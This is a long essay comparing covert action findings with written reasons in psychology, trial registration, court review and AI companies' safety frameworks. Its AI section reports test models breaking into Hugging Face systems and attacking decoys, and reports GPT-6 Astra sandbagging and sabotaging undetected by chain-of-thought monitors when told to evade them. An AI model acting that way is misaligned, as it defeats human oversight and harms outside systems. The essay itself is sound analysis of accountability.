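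The reports may also have become less independent. According to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, one current and two former officials said that some analysts avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. The CIA had also stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the intelligence agencies' views, and five current and former officials said the council had produced no assessments focused on the war in Iran.

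The agencies gave a more reassuring account. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in the director's office said the number of assessments was close to historic levels. Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Her successor, Jay Clayton, resumed the election threat briefings to Congress that her office had stopped, and one intelligence official said the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again, according to Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*.

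On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urges the new majority to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to chair both intelligence committees, and either committee can ask for the October finding's legal basis. That right applies only to covert actions, so it would not cover the Justice Department's opinion on the military boat strikes unless the CIA had also relied on it.

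## What studies of accountability, research registration and court review show about reasons written first

The history of covert action cannot show how much written reasons matter, because few operations have public files and there is no comparable group of operations that Presidents approved without any record. Better evidence comes from psychology, medicine and the courts, where researchers and judges have compared what people wrote before acting with what they claimed afterwards. None of this evidence is about secret operations, so some of the results apply only loosely to covert action findings.

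### Remembering a forecast

On February 20, 1972, just before President Nixon arrived in China, students in Israel estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of his visit, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Students also made forecasts for his trip to the Soviet Union that May. After each trip, researchers asked them without warning to recall their original estimates as accurately as they could. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) compared the two sets of answers.

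About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent among students who recalled their forecasts two weeks later, and 84 percent among those who did so three to six months later. On the fitted trend line, students remembered a 20 percent forecast as about 61 percent. For events they believed had not happened, their errors ran in the expected direction, with remembered probabilities too low, only slightly more often than chance would produce.

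The groups were small, and only about half of the original students were in class for the second session. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward*, credit this experiment and another by Fischhoff with launching research on hindsight bias. The basic effect has held up. In 2021 Chen, Feldman and colleagues repeated a different early Fischhoff experiment, in which people who know an outcome try to answer as if they did not, and found the bias again.

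The students had no obvious reason to lie, so this looks like innocent rationalization after the fact. Writing down their forecasts did little to prevent it. The researchers also asked some classmates who had missed the first session what they would have predicted. About 69 percent of these classmates showed the bias for events they believed had happened, compared with 74 percent of the students who had made real forecasts. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to estimate the classmates' earlier views from other people's answers. Still, it suggests that a written record corrects someone's memory only if they reread it.

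The experiment was about probabilities, which findings rarely contain. A statement that an operation was important won't help a President remember, two years later, how risky he thought it was. He could find that in the supporting document's section on risks, especially if it gave odds. The CIA has reason to know the value of such a record, since its Center for the Study of Intelligence has published an account of the Nixon experiment, including the 84 percent figure.

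### Explaining a position before and after taking it

People who expect to explain themselves may think harder, or they may just prepare a defense. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested when each happens. They asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, a nuclear freeze and university tuition. Some were promised anonymity and expected no conversation. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these, some had learned that the other participant was liberal, some had learned that the participant was conservative, and some knew nothing about the participant's views.

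Half of the participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards. Raters then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A 1 meant the writer saw only one side, and a 3 meant the writer recognized competing considerations without connecting them.

| Expected to explain their views to | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
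|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who had not yet taken a position and did not know what their partner believed, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from any direction. People who had already taken a position thought more simply when they expected to explain it, and mostly listed reasons why they were right. Among people who expected no conversation, those who had taken a position scored about the same as those who had not, so taking a position did not by itself simplify their thinking. The differences are modest, around half a point on a seven-point scale, and more complex thinking is not always better.

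Participants who had not yet taken a position tended to move toward their partner's politics if they knew what those were. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.48 before talking to a liberal and 4.36 before talking to a conservative, compared with 4.80 for people who expected no conversation. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move to their audience's position and return to their own when the audience disappears.

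By these standards, a CIA officer who drafts a finding for a President who has already announced what he wants is poorly placed, because the audience's view is known and the decision is settled. The December 1985 finding, which the CIA wrote to protect itself after the flight to Tehran, is an extreme case. An officer who must show a draft to a lawyer from another department, before anyone has promised the President anything, is in a situation closer to that of the people who scored 2.05.

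Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias and when it increases it. They concluded that accountability helps most when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment. A covert action finding automatically meets few of these demanding conditions.

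Accountability during a failing project can do harm. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. An angry congressional committee might have the same effect on officials whose operation is going badly. Judging officials on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out could help. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favor this approach but identifies blind spots in the research. In government, officials might complete the procedure without thinking, as members of the 40 Committee may have done when they voted by telephone.

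### Naming the outcome of a heart trial in advance

Medical researchers can rationalize in a way that is easy to measure. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the drug lowers blood pressure but does not reduce deaths, the researchers can write up the trial as though blood pressure had been the main outcome from the start. Registration is meant to prevent this by making them name their main outcome in a dated public database.

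*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose.

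Registration may not be the whole cause of the fall from 57 to 8 percent. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute was also more closely involved in designing the later trials. The use of placebos hardly changed, so tougher comparisons do not seem to explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause. Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public. In those trials, researchers publicly recorded the main outcome before publishing the result, but after the trial had begun.

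Registration also works less well when nobody compares the paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so. Of the 67 trials, 58 did not meet this standard. Researchers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. The team did not try to judge whether these discrepancies affected the trials' conclusions, and many may not have.

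The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, even with the plans and papers in hand. A dated record let outsiders prove that authors had departed from their plans, but the journals often chose not to publish the corrections.

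### A plan on file and a plan that somebody reviews

Psychologists adopted a similar practice, called preregistration, in the 2010s. *Psychological Science* began awarding badges to papers whose authors had posted a plan, but nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the papers that had earned the badge by November 2017. They found 27 studies with a clear and sufficiently detailed plan. The researchers followed the plan completely in 2 of these studies and disclosed every change in 1. In the other 24, they made at least one change that they did not fully disclose.

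Another 11 plans were too hard to identify or too incomplete to check. Even among the 27, Claesen and colleagues did not count a deviation when a vague plan was compatible with what the researchers did. This was fair to the researchers, but it made vague plans harder to break. Similarly, covert action findings that only call an operation important are harder for their signers to break.

Filing a plan may improve the planning. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and were much more likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed, 55 percent against 23 percent. But the share of positive results was almost identical, 69 and 68 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that filing a plan stops people from adjusting their analysis until they get a positive result. Careful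 researchers may also be more likely to preregister, so preregistration may not be what improved the planning.

The economists Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined almost 16,000 test statistics from randomized trials in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs that researchers had massaged their results, but those signs were weaker when researchers had also filed a complete plan of analysis.

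In a registered report, reviewers criticize the plan before the researchers have any results, and the journal decides then whether to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

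This is the largest difference in the psychology studies, but it has several possible causes. Reviewers can remove loopholes from the plan, and researchers promised publication have less reason to want a positive result. Researchers may also choose this format for ideas they are less sure about. Two years later, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still thought there was relatively little evidence on whether registered reports were working as intended.

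An unreviewed plan may not prevent a mistake, but it can help expose one if outsiders can read it. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023) credited preregistration and other careful practices for the success of the team's own replications. Critics read the team's filed plans and found that it had not preregistered the analysis behind the paper's main claim, although the paper said it had. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The team accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

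### The Chenery rule

American courts have a rule against government agencies defending past decisions with new reasons. It comes from SEC v. Chenery, a 1943 Supreme Court case about a utility company whose managers had bought its stock while it was being reorganized. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange this stock on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought earlier court decisions on the duties of managers forbade it. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not. The Commission's lawyers offered other reasons, based on its experience with such companies, but the Court refused to consider them because courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order.

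The Commission then reconsidered and reached the same result, citing its experience as the reason. The Court upheld that order in 1947. The rule made the agency itself adopt the new reasons and take responsibility for them, instead of leaving its lawyers to supply them in court, but it did not protect the managers' stock.

Judges still disagree about how strictly to hold agencies to the reasons they first gave. In 2017 the Trump administration moved to end a program that protected from deportation people brought to the United States as children. After a court found the explanation inadequate, a new Secretary of Homeland Security wrote a memorandum with further reasons. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider reasons missing from the original explanation. The department could expand on its first reasons or make a new decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected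 that the rule was meant for arguments lawyers invent during a lawsuit, and that an agency head's own later explanation should count. His version would be more efficient, but it would let officials see which of their reasons had failed before writing better ones.

### The census question

The reasons an agency gives at the time of a decision may not be its real ones, though the Chenery rule assumes they are. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced in a memorandum that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

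Ross put this reason in writing when he announced the decision, two years before the census, so nobody could accuse him of making it up after seeing the results. But the documents the government produced in court showed that he had started working toward a citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request the data. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after those attempts failed and Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself.

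In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the stated reason seemed "contrived", and sent the matter back to the department. The Court held that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask about citizenship, but Ross lost because the majority did not believe he had acted for the reason he gave. The administration dropped the question the following month, with little time left to print the forms. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of almost any policy could now look for a hidden motive.

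The judges could not have detected the pretext from Ross's memorandum alone. They needed the earlier emails and drafts, which the government had to hand over. Investigators of the Iran arms sales relied on similar documents.

It is hard to bring a case like this about a covert action. People harmed by a secret operation may not know whom to sue, and the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of the case. The President also has more protection than a cabinet secretary, because the Supreme Court decided in 1992 that he is not an "agency" under the statute people usually sue under in such cases. Judges also defer more to the government on national security. In 2018 the Court upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Opponents argued that his statements revealed hostility to Muslims, but the majority accepted the security rationale after a limited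 review.

### Secret reasons and legal cover

In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, argues that the reasons for a secret decision are worth writing down even if ordinary courts and the public cannot read them. Officials who make classified decisions often have to explain them to somebody, such as lawyers in other departments, congressional committees or the secret court that approves surveillance. Deeks thinks this can bring some of the benefits of public explanation, including better decisions, restraint on officials and easier ways to hold them accountable.

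The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in *Giving Reasons* (1995) how a reason can bind the person who gives it. A reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. If a President writes that the CIA may sabotage a port because it ships missile parts, his reason also applies to other ports that ship them, including one in a friendly country. If he leaves that port alone, anyone who has read the first finding can ask him why. A secret reason can bind him in the same way, as long as the same reader sees both decisions. But members of Congress and their staff change over time, and a briefer can choose whom to tell, so the CIA may remember the earlier reason better than its overseers do.

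One objection is that officials write such papers for legal cover. The best-known example is the Justice Department's 2002 memos on interrogation, which gave CIA officers a defense against prosecution. An official who wants cover imagines a hostile prosecutor reading the paper years later, so he has reason to choose the safest words and to stop looking once he has an argument that will hold up. Tetlock's participants did their simplest thinking in a similar situation, when they already had a position to defend.

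But a request for cover gives the lawyer some power. She can refuse to sign, as a CIA lawyer did in January 1986 when he would not endorse North's plan for selling missiles, or insist on limits the operators did not want. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody looks for the file when a lawyer stops a proposal early and there is no scandal, whereas approvals that went wrong become famous. The public record therefore probably makes secret legal review look weaker than it is, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. Deeks had the advantage of having worked inside the system, but insiders may also be inclined to think well of it.

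### What carries over to secret decisions

Reasons have to be written early to be useful, and secrecy does not prevent this. The law sets the start of the operation as the deadline for a finding, but the experiments suggest that this is too late. Tetlock's participants became defensive once they had marked a position on a scale, before they had acted. For a President, the equivalent may be a remark to an aide weeks before anyone drafts a finding. A statute can do little about that remark, but a President could ask for written options and objections before stating a preference.

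Detail is riskier in a secret document than in a trial registry, since a leak could expose an agent or an ally. But much of the useful detail does not identify anyone. The sentence "We expect arms shipments to fall by half within a year" reveals nothing about sources, and it would let a reader see a year later whether officials had changed the operation's purpose. Officials could also write more frankly in a classified paper than in a public one, because they do not have to worry about how it will look in a newspaper unless they expect it to leak.

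The hardest thing to reproduce for covert action is an independent reader who can compare the reasons with what happened. Anyone with a few hours could have checked the trials in the COMPare project. For a covert action, different people may hold the finding, the supporting document and the operational cables, and the committees depend on the agency for most of them. Adding a few cleared readers would help more than another signature, if those readers could see the cables.

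The people who read written reasons also need some power over those who write them. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could not ignore the Supreme Court, whereas medical journals could ignore most of the correction letters. Editors who use registered reports can turn a study down before it starts. The congressional committees cannot veto a covert action, and the President can overrule or replace the lawyers who advise him. A reader without a veto may still have influence if somebody in authority listens, as CIA Director George Tenet did for a while after the inspector general's report on interrogation.

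## What AI companies wrote down before acting, and what they did afterwards

Some AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards or limits. Outsiders can compare these policies with what the companies do later, which they cannot do with a classified finding.

Employees also write test reports and recommendations for the executives who decide whether to release a model. These internal decision records are the closest match to a finding and its supporting papers, and few people outside the company read them. Emails and private notes usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. They may be franker than official documents, but they record one person's thinking, which may not be why the company acted.

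### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), it explained why it was building such systems anyway. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, proving this would require large models.

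Anthropic admitted that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to accelerate progress. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of drifting from this position. According to a summary of the post, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

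The 2023 essay only partly supports this complaint. Its discussion of frontier models expresses reluctance to speed up the field but contains no promise to stay behind the leading companies. If Anthropic's leaders made that promise, they seem to have made it in conversation, and outsiders have no dated text to compare with the later releases. Investigators had the same problem with McFarlane's claim that Reagan had orally approved the first Israeli missile shipments.

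The essay was easier to check on one point, Anthropic's plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made the commitments that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the central one, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, and it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the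 risk acceptable.

Anthropic believes the policy changed its behavior. To meet the level 3 standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own, flattering account, but it links a specific written requirement to the classifiers built to meet it. Few of the covert action files contain evidence that specific.

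But Anthropic also says it could meet the level 3 standard at reasonable cost. The policy had not yet been tested against a safeguard that the company could not afford or did not know how to build.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one set of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the demanding safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to try to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By its own description, the previous policy had applied regardless of what other developers did.

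In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

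The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The policy itself adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and could have made it then.

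Anthropic says it recognized at the time that some of the later safeguards would probably be impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. It wrote this account after things had gone badly, and people can misremember what they used to believe, as the Israeli students did with their forecasts of Nixon's trip, so the account is worth checking against older texts. The blank upper levels fit it, because they suggest that Anthropic did not know how to meet them. But Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the policy in May 2025 did not make the commitment depend on government help.

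Anthropic changed the pledge before having to act on it. The company said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. So although outsiders can see that the pledge changed, they cannot point to a model that the old version would have stopped.

Like Reagan's 1983 finding on Nicaragua, the new policy was more candid than the one it replaced but made later departures from it harder to prove. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have chosen a less visible route by setting easily achieved safeguards for levels 4 and 5. The pledge to pause would then have stayed in the policy with little force, and few readers would have noticed.

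Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on a public page. The page has marked-up comparisons for smaller revisions, including 2.2 and 3.1, but not for 3.0, so readers have to compare 3.0 with the previous version themselves. The changelog in a later edition (2026) lists four more versions between April 2 and July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic maintained that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. The policies show that the specific commitment did change, but a commitment stated as broadly as "scaling AI safely" is compatible with both policies, much as "important to the national security" is compatible with almost any operation.

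### What the Risk Reports add

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to explain itself more often, by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. It must always include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A Risk Report has to explain what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are working against that harm, and how high the overall risk is. It should also give Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. A covert action finding contains nothing like this. Senator Cranston's proposal for an analysis of covert arms transfers was much narrower, and it failed.

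Anthropic can remove passages from the report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. In some circumstances an outside expert must see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of its reasoning. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who must have no major conflicts of interest. When Anthropic released the policy, its models did not yet require a review, though it was running trials.

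The reports contain less about promises. Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments". The company will grade its own progress and says it will strive not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. It has promised to keep both old and new Roadmaps online, so outsiders can compare them if it does lower a goal.

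Together these documents give outsiders more of Anthropic's reasoning than the old policy did, and less to hold the company to.

### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing a model only if that risk was "high" or lower.

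OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 15, 2025, sorted models by capability instead. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. At that level OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

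The rule is less strict than it sounds because OpenAI also writes the standard that lets it resume. In April 2025, a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not written this standard. The company said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

OpenAI's 2025 text handles competition more openly than Anthropic's early policy seems to have. If a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. A reader in 2025 could therefore see in advance which excuse OpenAI might use and what it would have to do first.

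A published rule also lets outsiders accuse a company of breaking it. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated its own safety commitments, and thereby a new California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

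The rule for Critical models first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing its GPT-6 Astra model. A few weeks earlier, during a test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
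| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and explained why its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra and published its system card, a long report on tests and safeguards |

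OpenAI published its first statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. The statement listed new controls, including isolated test environments, encryption, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

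The framework called for a "halt", but OpenAI did not halt everything. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI could defend this because it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and because it had arguably specified the safeguards the rule called for by listing stricter controls. Both arguments are reasonable readings of the text, which makes the rule hard to break.

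The company had also expected to update the framework first, but it had not done so. On August 18 it said only that it would revise the framework, and on September 1 it applied the same two tests for Critical as in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The article also says that most of the framework dates from 2023, which is a little misleading because OpenAI rewrote the categories and thresholds in April 2025.

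OpenAI said the pauses delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 percent of whatever it monitored. Outsiders have no way to measure this figure, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* remarked that it was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to until a new framework appeared.

It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the slowdown. The two-week pause followed the break-in, which would have alarmed any company. But OpenAI said it tightened some rules specifically because of its August 7 conclusion about Astra. From that date, for example, it monitored all use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests. This is modest evidence that the company acted while still unsure because of a threshold written years earlier.

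### The reasons for releasing Astra

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the release. It reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the host computer. The company still concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for release.

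It offered figures to support this. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set up decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

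These are good reasons by the standard of a finding. They are dated, were written before anyone knew how the release would go, and are specific enough for later events to prove them wrong. If Astra goes after a real target in ordinary use, OpenAI cannot easily claim that it expected this.

Critics had little time to respond, though. On September 1 OpenAI would not say exactly when it would release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had also restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it gave its reasons publicly, and outsiders learned about the restart afterwards. The restart was arguably as important as the release, because the framework treats developing a Critical model as dangerous in itself.

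*Path to Astra* also left out an important weakness. It described a monitoring system that reads the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and stops suspicious activity. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor this way than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI had said that the system card would give more detail, and it published that detail on the day of release. But someone who read only the earlier explanation would have thought this second layer of protection was stronger than it was.

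The decoy result also looked less impressive within a week. On September 9 OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the decoy test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The card lists such changes by date. Without that list, a later reader might have assumed that OpenAI had stated this reservation when it decided to release the model.

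### The emails and notes in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later sued, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's top deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they described a nonprofit that would not need to earn a financial return and would encourage its researchers to publish. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, explaining publicly that it would need billions of dollars, largely for computing power.

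Emails from the time complicate the first explanation. In January 2016, a few weeks after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI itself published this exchange in March 2024, days after Musk first sued, to show that he had known and approved.

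Musk's side relied on private notes by Greg Brockman, another founder and the deputy Musk accused. In late 2017 Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they switched to a for-profit structure three months later. Musk's lawyers argued that this showed the founders were reassuring him while planning something else. OpenAI answered that the lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. It said that Brockman was thinking through a difficult negotiation, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it.

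The notes are good evidence that Brockman saw a possible conflict between what the founders might say and what they might do. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI had decided, since people often write down options they later reject. The 2017 talks partly support OpenAI's 2019 public explanation, because the founders were already worried about how to raise enough money.

No court has decided whose reading is right. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not decide on OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

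The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its conclusion. Fortune reported that she said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict concerned the deadline for Musk to sue, so neither side can fairly cite it as proof of what the founders intended.

OpenAI publicly announced its change of structure in 2019. The founders' private notes about it became public only through a lawsuit by one of the richest people in the world, more than eight years after they were written.

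### Records that outsiders have not seen

OpenAI's framework produces written records for releases like Astra's. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The company promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, with limits on highly sensitive information.

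The public gets a separate account, which OpenAI may shorten or redact. *Path to Astra* does not mention the group's recommendation or name the people who approved the release. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside OpenAI has seen the group's record for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group recommended release without reservations, asked for more tests, or was overruled. They also have not seen what persuaded executives to restart training on August 28.

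The people who knew the framework best may no longer be there to compare the records. The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, a month before the company had to apply the framework's rule for Critical models. OpenAI has described the move as streamlining.

Anthropic's public explanation of its policy change does not include earlier drafts of version 3.0, any objections from staff, or any discussion of what a pause would have cost the company. If commercial pressure played a part, it would appear in those papers, just as the real origin of the census question appeared in the Commerce Department's emails.

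Anthropic plans to keep much better records of its technical work. Under version 3.0, it aims to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It would report the project's status and any noteworthy findings to the public in its Risk Reports, but keep the logs to itself.

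## What a finding for an AI company would need, and where the comparison fails

Since 2025, several governments have begun requiring AI companies to put safety information in writing, and the companies have promised further documents. Most of these documents explain how a company manages a risk, but few explain why it decided to take the risk, which is what a covert action finding is for.

### What AI companies have to write

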